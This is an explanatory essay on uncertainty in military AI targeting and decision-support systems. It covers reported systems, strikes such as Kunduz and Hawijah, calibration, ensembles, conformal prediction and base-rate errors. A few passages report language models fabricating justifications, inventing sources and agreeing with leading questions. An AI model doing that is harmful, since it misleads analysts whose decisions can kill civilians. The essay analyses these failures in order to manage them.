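# Uncertainty in military AI for targeting and decision support: how to manage it and when to withdraw a system

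## Military decision support systems and the meaning of uncertainty

A decision support system is a computer tool that gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Navigation software that proposes a route is a civilian example. Armed forces use such tools for supply, maintenance and air defence, and also to find, rank and describe people and objects they might attack. This last use, targeting, is the subject here. A targeting tool may describe what a sensor picked up ("armoured vehicle"), predict what will happen ("the convoy will turn north") or recommend an action ("strike with artillery"). The name deserves some caution because, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, the word "support" presupposes a benefit, while in many reported cases the tools seem to diminish the human role.

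Every output of a military decision support system comes with uncertainty, meaning whatever remains unknown about whether the output matches the facts or suits the decision at hand. An output can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a detector that correctly identifies an enemy soldier who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through capture, surrender or wounds, and so protected from attack). A strike based on that identification would be unlawful.

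### One target, from detection to assessment

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and later ones lead back to earlier ones.

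Suppose a drone films a truck leaving a warehouse at the edge of a town. Detection software can pick out the truck because its shape or heat signature matches a known type of vehicle, or because its movement departs from what the software treats as normal. The software is attractive because it saves the analyst from watching every hour of video, but it also means the analyst doesn't see the traffic it left out.

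Identification means working out what the truck is and who it belongs to. A fusion tool might combine the video with a radar track, intercepted calls and written reports. Analysts might also use network analysis on the driver's phone records, reasoning that someone who receives far more calls than anyone else in a suspected group may have a leading role in it. By this stage, the output is inferred rather than directly measured by sensors.

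Nomination means putting the truck forward as a possible target for a human to decide on. At this stage, a system can score the truck, rank it against other candidates and propose a weapon. The ranking requires a number for something like military importance, which must come from either a person or a training process.

Staff then estimate the harm to civilians using a collateral damage estimation tool, which models a weapon's effects on the target and whatever is near it. According to the ICRC report, existing tools are generally static, so staff must rerun them when the scene changes, and the tools may miss people walking or driving past at the moment of the strike.

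At approval, a commander reviews the case and decides. Much of the case comes from software, including the image, the label, the score, the damage estimate and perhaps a comparison of several plans. The commander still makes the legal judgement of whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. During the strike, tracking software can update the truck's position and flag civilians who enter the area, which may oblige the crew to call off the attack. Afterwards, image analysis can help people establish what the weapon hit and decide whether to strike again or open an investigation.

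A mistake early in this sequence tends to affect the later steps. If the map puts a clinic two streets from its true position, the damage estimate, the choice of weapon and the commander's file will all be based on that mistake, and they will appear to confirm one another.

### Systems in reported use

Armed forces want these tools because their sensors collect more data than analysts can read, because they hope to act faster than an opponent, and because they expect software to be more consistent than tired people. The ICRC report, citing a 2023 article in The Guardian, quotes a former Israel Defense Forces official as claiming that a system called Gospel produced 100 targets in a day, where staff had once produced 50 in a year. The figure does not show how many of those targets were correct. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Gospel, which proposes buildings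 and infrastructure as targets, and several other systems in use or development. Lavender, also Israeli, scores individuals using phone metadata, social media links and changes of residence. MetaConstellation, from the US company Palantir, merges satellite, radar and other feeds. The US Army has also received two of Palantir's Titan trucks, which carry targeting software. Little is publicly known about these systems. Information about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and accounts of Palantir's products often repeat the company's marketing. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every lethal action.

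The Maven Smart System is a Palantir software platform for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone footage. The platform combines imagery, automatic detections, maps and intelligence reports in one interface, where staff can nominate a target, match it with a weapon and send it for approval. It therefore covers several of the steps above. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired a version. Blanchard and Bruun cite the announcement among reported cases of language models being introduced into attack planning.

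### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these weapons from decision support systems by how their errors lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same false label from a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Autonomous weapons also operate only in the mission phase of the targeting cycle, while decision support systems can be used in any phase.

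The same hardware can be either kind of system, depending on its setting. The US Patriot air defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator orders the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself.

Merging several tools into one weakens the distinction further. The ICRC report describes a possible system that detects a target, estimates its role in the enemy's organisation, simulates several attacks and presents the best plan. People used to carry out those steps separately, and each of them could object. In the merged system, one person approves or rejects a single proposal. Unless that person knows something else about the target, they can only decide whether to trust the system. The result is still legally a human decision, but the human check may add very little protection for anyone near the target.

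This can be overstated, because a person who can refuse still has a power that matters. One expert whom Holland Michel interviewed also noted that military staff still hold specialised roles, many of which involve only one kind of tool. How much the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons matters depends on whether the approver has time to look, a source of information other than the system, and practical freedom to say no. An approver with a few seconds and a single screen has little more control than someone who switched on an autonomous weapon earlier that day, and possibly less than someone who carefully chose the weapon's target types and operating area.

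### Written rules and learned rules

Decision support dates from the 1970s, and as Wood and colleagues recount, the early systems were rule-based and relied on intricate, hand-built decision trees. Rule-based software always gives the same answer for the same inputs. For example, a program might use a formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and an engineer can point to the line of code that produced the result. Such software works poorly on problems that have too many conditions to write down. Some rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain as programmers kept adding rules.

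Machine learning uses examples in place of written rules. Developers collect labelled data, such as images of missiles, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs fit the labels. The model then scores a new object by how closely it matches the patterns in those examples. Developers don't specify which features identify a missile, and these are hard to work out from the trained model because it has millions of parameters.

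The ICRC report distinguishes rule-based tools from learned ones partly on the grounds that rule-based tools always give the same output for the same input, while learned ones may not. This is a little imprecise, because a trained image classifier with fixed parameters will normally give identical images the same score. But identical images hardly ever recur in the field, and a slight difference in how a sensor collects the data can cause an error. For a user, losing a readable rule probably matters more than any randomness in the model.

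Large language models, which developers train on huge quantities of text, mainly give users a way to query the other tools and write up their output. Vendors advertise that the models draft briefings, summarise intelligence and answer questions about the data in plain English. One US company has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose a munition for a target and was purportedly trained on material that includes military doctrine and humanitarian law. Blanchard and Bruun cite an article in The Intercept whose headline describes the chatbot's advice as "worthless". Free text can be wrong in more ways than a label can, and readers can't tell from a fluent summary that it has left out a report.

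### Uncertainty, assumption and bias

*The Machine Got it Wrong?* (2024), Holland Michel's shorter piece on the subject for Just Security, opens with a system that labels a child playing with a stick as an adult carrying a gun. Part of the uncertainty in that label comes from the training data, which may have included few or no children with sticks. A user who sees only the label cannot tell how many it included. Sensors also add uncertainty. For example, an infrared satellite does not record colour, which matters if colour is what distinguishes a civilian vehicle from a military one.

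An assumption is a rule, written by people or learned from data, that gives meaning to a measurement. If the measurement is speed, the assumption might be that anything approaching at more than 300 knots is a potential threat. Programmers might write this into the software as an instruction to mark the object in red. A learned system may arrive at much the same rule if enough of its training examples of threats flew that fast. The rule may work well where no civil aircraft fly, but in mixed airspace it will mark airliners, which often exceed 300 knots and sometimes head towards military installations.

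Assumptions about people are harder to check. Holland Michel cites reporting that in Gaza, frequently changing phone numbers has been one of the indicators used to code a person as a combatant. Civilians there also change numbers often, because they lose their phones or because military operations cut off their service. The ICRC report describes SKYNET, an American data analytics system that used location and phone records to estimate who belonged to al-Qaeda. It gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of membership than many actual members. Reporters who cover an armed group visit the same places and speak to the same people as its members.

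Bias here means a systematic difference between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those in which people use it. A tool that treats anyone with a gun as a threat will repeatedly mistake armed farmers guarding livestock for threats. Prejudice in the training data can cause such a difference, but it can also arise without prejudice. Holland Michel argues in Just Security that no system is free of bias in every context, which is close to true by definition, since every system has some setting that nobody built it for. He recommends confining a system to situations where its biases are less likely to arise, which requires someone to know what they are.

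The assumption that a new phone number indicates a fighter biases the system against displaced civilians. A user who doesn't know about the assumption or the bias faces an uncertainty that the screen doesn't show.

Holland Michel also concludes, more disputably, that computers do not fail except through hacking or malfunction. He writes that they produce outputs in accordance with their code, and that if people kill a child on a system's recommendation, the people were at fault. This is right about responsibility, because it stops anyone from blaming software for an attack, but it is awkward as a description of outputs. If a system labels a child with a stick "adult with a gun", the label is false whoever is responsible, and engineers need a word for false outputs in order to count them. He also acknowledges in his own ICRC report that decision support systems "can and do fail".

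### What more data can settle

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when more information would reduce it. A second camera angle may show that the object is a stick, another hour of watching may show who gets out of the truck, and more training images of children may improve the next version of the software. Aleatory uncertainty would remain even with complete records of the past. An enemy unit's choice tonight between Route A and Route B is, for practical purposes, aleatory.

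More observations can make an estimate of an enemy's habits more precise without making its next move more predictable. Suppose that analysts have watched 100 enemy convoys and that 70 took Route A. Their estimate of how often convoys take that route is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100)). After 10,000 convoys with the same split, the margin would fall to about 0.9 points, but the next convoy would still have roughly a 30% chance of taking Route B. The calculation also assumes that the enemy's habits stay the same. An opponent who learns that Route A is being watched may switch routes, and the 10,000 observations would then be a poor guide to where the next convoy will go.

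Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the sources and time available. Intent looks irreducibly uncertain on video, because analysts can only infer it from behaviour, but an intercepted order might settle much of the question. A commander who has two minutes cannot remove uncertainty that would take another hour to resolve. Waiting or checking another source makes sense while it could still reduce the uncertainty. After that, further data mostly makes the proposal look more certain, and the commander has to ask whether the attack would still be acceptable if the prediction were false.

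## Where the uncertainty comes from

The source of the uncertainty determines whether a second look would help the commander. Another hour of video may clear up a blurred image, but it won't correct a damage model that leaves out secondary explosions. In the ICRC report, Holland Michel lists sources of uncertainty that affect decision support systems with or without machine learning. They are, in the order that data pass through a system, inaccurate or unrepresentative inputs, corrupted or faked data, wrong settings, an incomplete model, prediction itself, the display, and the state of the user.

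### Inaccurate, skewed and faked inputs

A satellite navigation reading gives a single point, but the object may be anywhere in an area around it. Holland Michel, citing Human Rights Watch, notes in the ICRC report that the coordinates US forces often used to locate targets early in the Iraq War were accurate only to within 100 metres. A circle with that radius covers about 31,000 square metres (π × 100²), enough for dozens of houses in a dense town. A more precise bomb would only have hit the wrong point more reliably. In open desert, the same error might make no difference to civilians.

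Sensors also miss things. A camera can't see through a roof, so an image with no people in it doesn't prove that the building is empty. Written reports contain mistakes too, and a record that was right when someone made it may be out of date by the time of an attack.

Data can be accurate and still give a false picture of an area. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists the availability of sensors among the factors that skew military data. If drones spend most of their hours over one district, most detections will come from there, and a map of detections will partly reflect where the drones flew. If staff respond by sending more drones to that district, they will make the skew worse. Holland Michel warns of a similar loop in targeting, where a biased system's results become the data for its next predictions.

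He also writes that combining several imperfect sources can increase the total uncertainty. Combining sources can also reduce uncertainty. If a radar picks up an unfamiliar shape on a road, a camera may show whether it is a truck or a tank. The result depends heavily on whether the software has matched the right records. If it attaches an intercepted call to the wrong truck, the combined description is false even though both sources are accurate.

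In war, opponents will deliberately falsify some of the data a system receives. They can broadcast fake radio signals, spread fabricated media online or interfere with the links that carry data to the system. They may also craft inputs that cause a learned model to make errors its operators don't notice. Taking more readings usually helps with ordinary measurement errors, which tend to fall in different directions, but faked data all support the same false conclusion, so collecting more of them strengthens it. Corroboration therefore has to come from a source the opponent is unlikely to have reached.

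### Wrong settings and the Kunduz hospital strike

Many tools need a person to enter information or choose parameters. An analyst may enter the wrong number of targets in software that assigns weapons to them. A planning tool may prioritize speed when civilians are present and their safety should come first. In both cases, the software can work as designed and still produce a bad plan.

Uncertainty can also come from a setting that someone chose deliberately and that the user of the output never sees. The ICRC report cites anonymous Israeli intelligence officials who told The Guardian that changes to a targeting algorithm in the first weeks of the war in Gaza in 2023 lowered the threshold at which it identified people as members of a combatant group. A lower threshold will normally flag more actual members and more people who aren't members, and the user can see the same label as before even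 though the evidence for it is weaker.

The US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 involved a simpler problem, which was that nobody had loaded the no-strike list. The crew of an AC-130U gunship attacked a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) and killed 42 people. According to CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, the intended target was an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away.

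A CENTCOM summary memo confirms that MSF had given several US officials the hospital's correct coordinates, and that the location was properly entered in the no-strike list, a database of sites that forces must not attack. But *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack* (Hlad, 2015) reported that the gunship took off 69 minutes early. According to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*, the crew left at short notice without the list in the aircraft's onboard systems. Someone emailed the data during the flight, but it didn't arrive, and the sender didn't check whether it had.

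The missing list was one of several causes. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There's More To The Story* (2016) describes a crew that became disoriented and ignored rules of engagement and a warning. The hospital also roughly matched the description of the building the crew was looking for. CENTCOM attributed the strike to human errors made worse by process and equipment failures, and said fatigue and a high pace of operations also contributed. The list might have prevented the attack, but only if someone had checked the aim point against it.

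This kind of error is hard to notice because an area with no protected sites can look the same on a map as an area for which nobody has loaded the list. Designers can prevent this by adding a warning that the list is missing. The public version of the investigation redacts further details of the aircraft's system, so outsiders can't tell whether it had such a warning. After the strike, US forces began loading the list before take-off so that crews no longer depend on a message in flight, but this doesn't help if nobody has added a hospital to the list.

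### Incomplete models and prediction

A model is a simplified description of the situation, so it may leave out something that matters even with the right data and settings. In June 2015, an air strike on a bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. According to the ICRC report, the collateral damage estimate for the strike was low but did not account for secondary explosions, meaning the detonation of explosives already at the target. During the investigation, a military official remarked that anyone who knew the target was a factory for vehicle bombs should not have assumed the estimate was accurate.

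A strike in Mosul, Iraq, in March 2017 caused 105 civilian casualties after another secondary explosion that the estimate had not covered. Analysts knew that civilians were present but didn't know that the building might contain explosives. They would have had to discover the explosives before they could correct for the gap in the model, whereas staff at Hawijah could have corrected for it using what they already knew about the target. A written warning that the tool ignores secondary explosions would therefore help more in a case like Hawijah than in one like Mosul.

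Air defence software can have the same kind of gap. Holland Michel cites the civilian airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. In both cases, the target recognition systems didn't use data from air traffic control. The operators probably knew this but were still convinced they were aiming at hostile military aircraft.

Designers have to leave things out of a model, so adding detail doesn't remove uncertainty entirely. A map can show a river without showing whether a truck could cross it today, and a simulation of a firefight in a city can't reproduce the decisions of every soldier and resident. Which omissions matter depends on the attack.

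Prediction adds further uncertainty. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from those that involve people. A falling bomb follows known equations that engineers can test repeatedly. There are no comparable equations for how an enemy commander will respond to the bomb, and there is little combat data from which to learn a substitute. The designers of a simulation may assume that the enemy will try to limit its own losses. If the commander is willing to sacrifice a unit to delay an advance, the simulation's prediction will be wrong, however detailed it is.

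The confidence score beside a prediction usually reflects how closely the case resembles earlier ones. If the system is poorly calibrated, a score of 85% may not mean an 85% chance of being right. The score also does not account for the possibility that the enemy has changed its habits since the developers collected their data.

### The display and the user

Correct information can still mislead people if the screen presents it badly. In 1988, the crew of a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to the ICRC report, a confusing interface contributed to the decision. Researchers also think that stress and mental overload contributed to the crew's failure to recognise the radar return as an airliner. According to the same report, confusing interfaces also contributed to two later incidents in Iraq in which air defence crews shot down friendly aircraft.

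Operators of the same system on another ship judged that the aircraft was not behaving in a hostile way. Both crews had access to its transponder signal, which identified it as civilian. Since the two crews still reached different conclusions, faulty sensor data can't fully explain the error.

Holland Michel therefore counts the user's fitness to decide as a source of uncertainty. A tired or distressed person is less likely to notice a problem with an output, and may not notice their own tiredness. Prior beliefs have a similar effect, as the air defence crews in Ukraine and Iran may illustrate. People may also accept a machine's output too readily (automation bias). A user's state can change during a single shift, so engineers can't measure it once and put it in a manual, as they can with a sensor's error.

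### What machine learning adds

Machine learning makes a system more sensitive to distribution shift, meaning differences between the data it was trained on and the data it receives in use. An ordinary image classifier divides its score among the categories it was trained on. If those are only tanks, trucks and buses, it will label a combine harvester as one of the three, sometimes with high confidence, unless its developers have added a way to reject unfamiliar objects.

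A small change in how a sensor collects images may create uncertainty even when the objects are familiar. According to the headline of a 2021 Defense One article cited in the ICRC report, a US Air Force targeting AI had a supposed success rate of 90% but an actual rate of about 25%.

The shift can also happen gradually. Suppose a system learns what normal traffic looks like in a city at peace. As fighting closes roads, residents drive at odd hours and take long detours, and the system marks more of their trips as abnormal although the software has not changed. Developers can update the model during use, but the new data may introduce new biases. If most of the recent examples come from one neighbourhood under attack, the updated model may work worse elsewhere.

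Viveros Álvarez, writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog, describes a hypothetical system that begins to treat all ambulances as military objectives after fighters misuse one. Viveros Álvarez is a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and opposes reliance on these systems in targeting. One case would rarely have this effect on a model trained on thousands of ambulances. The effect is more plausible if the training set contains very few, as it may when combat data are scarce.

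Developers often can't say what a large training set contains. They may know how many images it has but not how many show ambulances at night or people carrying farm tools. That makes it hard to predict which situations will cause trouble. Synthetic data, which a computer generates in place of real observations, adds another difficulty, according to Viveros Álvarez. If one model's output trains another, the second may inherit errors that its developers never see in the original data.

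Testing can reveal some of these failures, but testers can't try every combination of weather, terrain, behaviour and equipment, and some failures may appear only when several unusual conditions occur together. The problem grows with the number of tasks a system performs. A detector can miss a vehicle or mislabel it. A system that also rates the threat, recommends a weapon and predicts the enemy's response can get any of those wrong too.

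CSET warns that language models can confidently present incorrect information, fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, so it can produce a fluent sentence that has no support in the documents it is meant to summarise. For example, a model asked whether three intercepted messages connect a warehouse to an armed group might cite a fourth message that doesn't exist.

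Many language tools also choose partly at random among likely words, so the same question may get different answers. A small change of wording can alter the answer too. Contradictory answers show an analyst that there is a problem, but matching answers are weaker evidence that there isn't one, because a model can repeat the same mistake. CSET's warning is a good reason to check a summary against the original reports, but it is general and gives no error rate for intelligence material, so it can't be used to estimate how many summaries are wrong.

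### Proxies for intent and membership

Sensors can record a person's position, speed and phone activity, but not their intent or membership of an armed group, which are some of the most important facts in targeting. Designers therefore use proxies, which are measurable features that they treat as signs of these facts. A proxy is a kind of assumption, and it can hide uncertainty because the screen shows the conclusion without the reasoning that connects it to the measurement.

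A system might mark two people as associates because their phones exchange many calls. The number of calls may be right, but the conclusion also requires that each person is the only user of their phone and that frequent calls mean a working relationship within the group. Two brothers who never discuss the war could produce the same record. Viveros Álvarez worries that a system might treat even a shared school or a mutual acquaintance as a link to enemy fighters.

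Intent raises the same difficulty. A system might mark a vehicle as hostile because it drives unusually, comes from a certain area and appears soon after an enemy attack. A family fleeing the attack could meet all three conditions. In Just Security, Holland Michel gives the example of people digging beside a road at night. A system might treat this as a sign that they are planting a bomb, but in some countries road crews work at night because the days are too hot.

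Several assumptions may separate the sensor data from the conclusion. According to a Human Rights Watch investigation cited in the ICRC report, decision-makers approved an air strike on civilians in Gaza in December 2008 after mistaking oxygen tanks that the civilians were carrying for rockets. Even a correctly identified weapon may belong to a farmer guarding livestock. If a screen shows "armed adult, 90%", the number may measure only how closely the image resembles other images of armed adults, and it doesn't measure whether this armed person is a fighter.

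A proxy that is right about most people can still be wrong about most of those it marks. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and 100 of them are fighters. A pattern of phone use marks 90% of the fighters and only 2% of everyone else. It marks 90 fighters and 198 other people, so only about 31% of those marked are fighters (90 / 288). These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever fighters are a small part of the population under surveillance.

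Using several indicators can help if they supply separate evidence, but in a war they often don't. Bombing may force a family to move house, replace lost phones and travel by unfamiliar routes. A system that treats each change as another sign of membership in an armed group counts the same displacement three times. Its confidence rises with each indicator, although the analyst has learned little more than that the family fled.

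### How errors accumulate

These sources of uncertainty combine as an output passes from one tool to the next. Suppose five successive steps locate an object, identify it, connect it to an armed group, predict its movement and estimate the harm from a strike. If each step is right 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten steps, the figure falls to about 60%. For all five steps to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

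The steps in a real system seldom fail independently, because one wrong position on a map can affect several of them. If five steps are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right can range from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two steps ever fail in the same case, and 95% if all five always fail together.

Shared errors therefore improve the overall figure, but they can be harder to catch. An analyst may notice when one step fails alone, because its output may conflict with the other four, but may not notice an error that all five share.

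The 77% figure shows only how quickly small error rates add up when a decision depends on every step. It is also not the probability that an attack will go well, because some errors are harmless, such as a misplaced vehicle in an empty area, and others matter even when every calculation is right.

Human checks between the steps can slow the build-up of errors. If reviewers caught and corrected half of the errors at each step, each step would be right 97.5% of the time and all five would be right about 88% of the time. A system that merges the steps removes those checks unless its designers put them back.

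Merging the steps also makes the remaining uncertainty harder to show. Uncertainty about location is measured in metres, uncertainty about identity may be given as a probability, and uncertainty about whether a proxy indicates membership of an armed group may have no number. No single score can express all three. If the screen shows only the score from the last step, it may read 95% because that tool treated its inputs as correct. The user can't tell from that score whether to ask for another image, check the map or question the link to the armed group.

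## Measuring uncertainty and the limits of testing

Testers can check whether a confidence score of 95% is accurate by comparing scores with outcomes, if they have enough cases with known outcomes. They can then correct the scores where the two disagree. The result holds for objects, sensors and weather like those in the test, but armed forces often have to use a system in different conditions.

### Confidence scores and calibration

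An image classifier computes a raw number for each label it has learned, and a higher number means a closer match. A formula called softmax usually turns the raw numbers into confidence scores that add up to 1:

score of label k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw number for label k, and the sum covers all the labels. Raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus" give scores of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The formula doesn't guarantee that a label with a score of 84% is right 84% of the time. Large networks are often overconfident, because training keeps pushing the score of the correct label towards 100% even after the network has stopped improving on new images.

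A system is well calibrated if, of the outputs with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Testers measure this on labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. They sort the outputs into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its outputs that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

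ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

In bin b, n_b is the number of outputs, acc_b the share that were right and conf_b the average confidence. N is the total number of outputs. Suppose 1,000 outputs fall into two bins. The first holds 600 outputs with an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are right. The second holds 400 with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

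A low ECE can hide serious errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. If a detector's labels with 80% confidence are always right in clear weather but right only 60% of the time in snow, and half the test images show snow, the bin will show no calibration error. A commander planning an attack in snow needs the figure for snow. Calibrated scores can also be useless. In a town where 1% of objects are military, a program that gives every object a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish military objects from the rest.

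Developers can correct scores without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw number by the same constant, T, before applying softmax, and choose the T that best fits the outcomes in a separate labelled set. With T = 2, the score for "tank" in the example above falls from 84% to 63%. The order of the labels doesn't change, so this method can lower the score of a wrong label but can't replace it with the right one. Developers can also replace each score with the past accuracy of labels that had similar scores. If labels with scores near 90% were right 75% of the time, the screen shows 75%. Either correction can fail when conditions change. A value of T that suits summer images may leave the scores much too high in winter.

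Language models are harder to calibrate because their probabilities apply to pieces of text. A model may divide its probability between "warehouse" and "depot" even though either word would make the sentence true, so a low probability may only reflect a choice of wording. Users can ask the model to state its confidence, but the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text. Testers therefore have to check the stated numbers against known answers too, using the kind of material the model will handle in operation. A model that is well calibrated on general knowledge may be poorly calibrated on intercepted messages in a local dialect.

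In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, mentions that a model can check its own answer before the user sees it. She also says that such models tend to agree with the questioner. If an analyst asks a leading question, the model may give the expected answer and then confirm it, so a self-check is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

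### Ensembles

A single classifier's score doesn't show whether an image is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. Developers can get some evidence on this by training an ensemble, a group of models that do the same task. Each model starts from different random parameters or trains on a different sample of the data, and all of them then score the new image. The ensemble's score is the average of these scores, and their spread shows how far the models disagree.

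Suppose four models estimate the probability that a blurred vehicle in an image is military. If all four give 50%, then by every model's estimate the image is too ambiguous to classify the vehicle. If two give 95% and two give 5%, the average is still 50%, but a single model's estimate would depend on which model the developers happened to train.

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, separates these cases. Developers calculate the entropy of the average score, which is 1 bit in both cases, and subtract the average entropy of the individual models' scores. The difference is 0 when all four models give 50%, and about 0.71 bits when they split. A large difference points to epistemic uncertainty that more training examples might reduce. If the difference is close to 0 and the average score is near 50%, retraining on similar images probably won't help much, but a second sensor might.

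Agreement between the models is less informative than disagreement, because models trained on the same data have the same gaps. If no training image shows a missile from above, all four models may give a missile seen from that angle the same wrong label with high confidence. Training the models on data from different sensors would make their errors less alike. Running four models also takes about four times the computing power of running one, which matters on a small drone.

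### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the user a list of possible labels instead of just one, with a guarantee about how often the list will include the right label. Suppose developers want the list to include it 90% of the time and have 999 labelled images that they didn't use in training. For each image, they subtract the score of the correct label from 1. The result is close to 0 if the model did well and close to 1 if it did badly.

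They then sort the 999 results from smallest to largest and take the 900th. In general, they take the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration images and α is the permitted miss rate. If the 900th result is 0.85, the software lists every label that scores at least 0.15 (1 − 0.85) for a new image. If the scores are 0.60 for "tank", 0.30 for "truck" and 0.10 for "bus", the user sees "tank or truck".

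The guarantee is:

P(the list contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

It assumes exchangeability, which means that the new image is similar enough to the calibration images that it could have been any one of them. If so, its result is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions in the combined order, and it has at least a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest. The argument holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one. However, a poor model produces longer lists, and designers may decide to withhold an output when the list is too long to be useful.

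Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability assumption and is hard to avoid in war, partly because opponents have good reason to make their vehicles look different from those in the calibration set. If an object's correct label isn't one the model can assign, its list will always be wrong. If developers know how conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new ones, but they may not find out until the system has already made errors.

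The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, not for each target. Suppose a system examines 900 trucks and 100 ambulances. Its lists include the correct label for 855 trucks (95%) and 45 ambulances (45%). Since 900 of the 1,000 lists include the correct label, the system meets its 90% guarantee even though it leaves out "ambulance" for more than half of the ambulances.

Developers can set a separate threshold for ambulances if they have enough labelled examples. With fewer than 99, they can guarantee 99% coverage only by listing every label. Even with enough examples, the guarantee is an average over ambulances, including clean ones in daylight, so it may not hold for one that is muddy and half hidden by a wall. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual object. An analyst who looks only at objects that the software has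 flagged as military can't rely on the average either, because those objects aren't a typical sample.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The probability that a flagged object is military depends on the share of all objects that are military, just as the share of fighters in the town mattered in the phone example. Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are military, and the system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900.

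| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged objects are military (90 of 585). A vendor could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%, because the system classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of them correctly.

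Test sets often contain a much larger share of military objects than a town does, because testers want enough examples to measure detection. If half of the 10,000 objects were military, the same system would flag 4,500 military objects and 250 others, and about 95% of its flags would be right. Confidence scores calibrated on that test would be much too high in the town. Developers can correct them if they know the local share of military objects, but that may be hard to estimate during a war. If analysts know only that the share is between 0.5% and 2%, the chance that a flagged object is military is between 8% and 27%.

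If the system found all 100 military objects instead of 90, the share of its flags that are right would rise only from about 15% to about 17%. To make nine in ten flags right while the system still finds 90 military objects, developers would have to cut false alarms from 495 to 10, or about 0.1% of the non-military objects. A flag that is right 15% of the time may still be a good reason for an analyst to look at an object, since only about 0.1% of unflagged objects are military, but it is poor evidence for attacking the object.

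### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials approximates this limit. The true rate may be much lower, but the test doesn't rule out 1%, which at 1,000 nominations a day would mean about 10 wrong ones.

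Such volumes are realistic. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites defense officials who put the total at more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. According to GZERO Media (2026), which draws on Manson's reporting, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, an error rate of 1% would mean 50 errors a day. Some of these figures count targets processed and others count targets struck, but all are large compared with 300 trials.

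Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000. With 300 trials, a single error raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1%, the limit with no errors, to about 1.6%.

Many tests provide less evidence than their size suggests. Three hundred frames from one video of one truck are closer to a single trial than to 300. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over ten combinations of weather and terrain, each combination gets only 30, and the error rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 10% even if no errors occur. Results can also mislead when developers test many versions of a model and report only the best. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will complete 300 trials without an error,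 even though it is no better than the others. Developers need to test the chosen version again on new cases.

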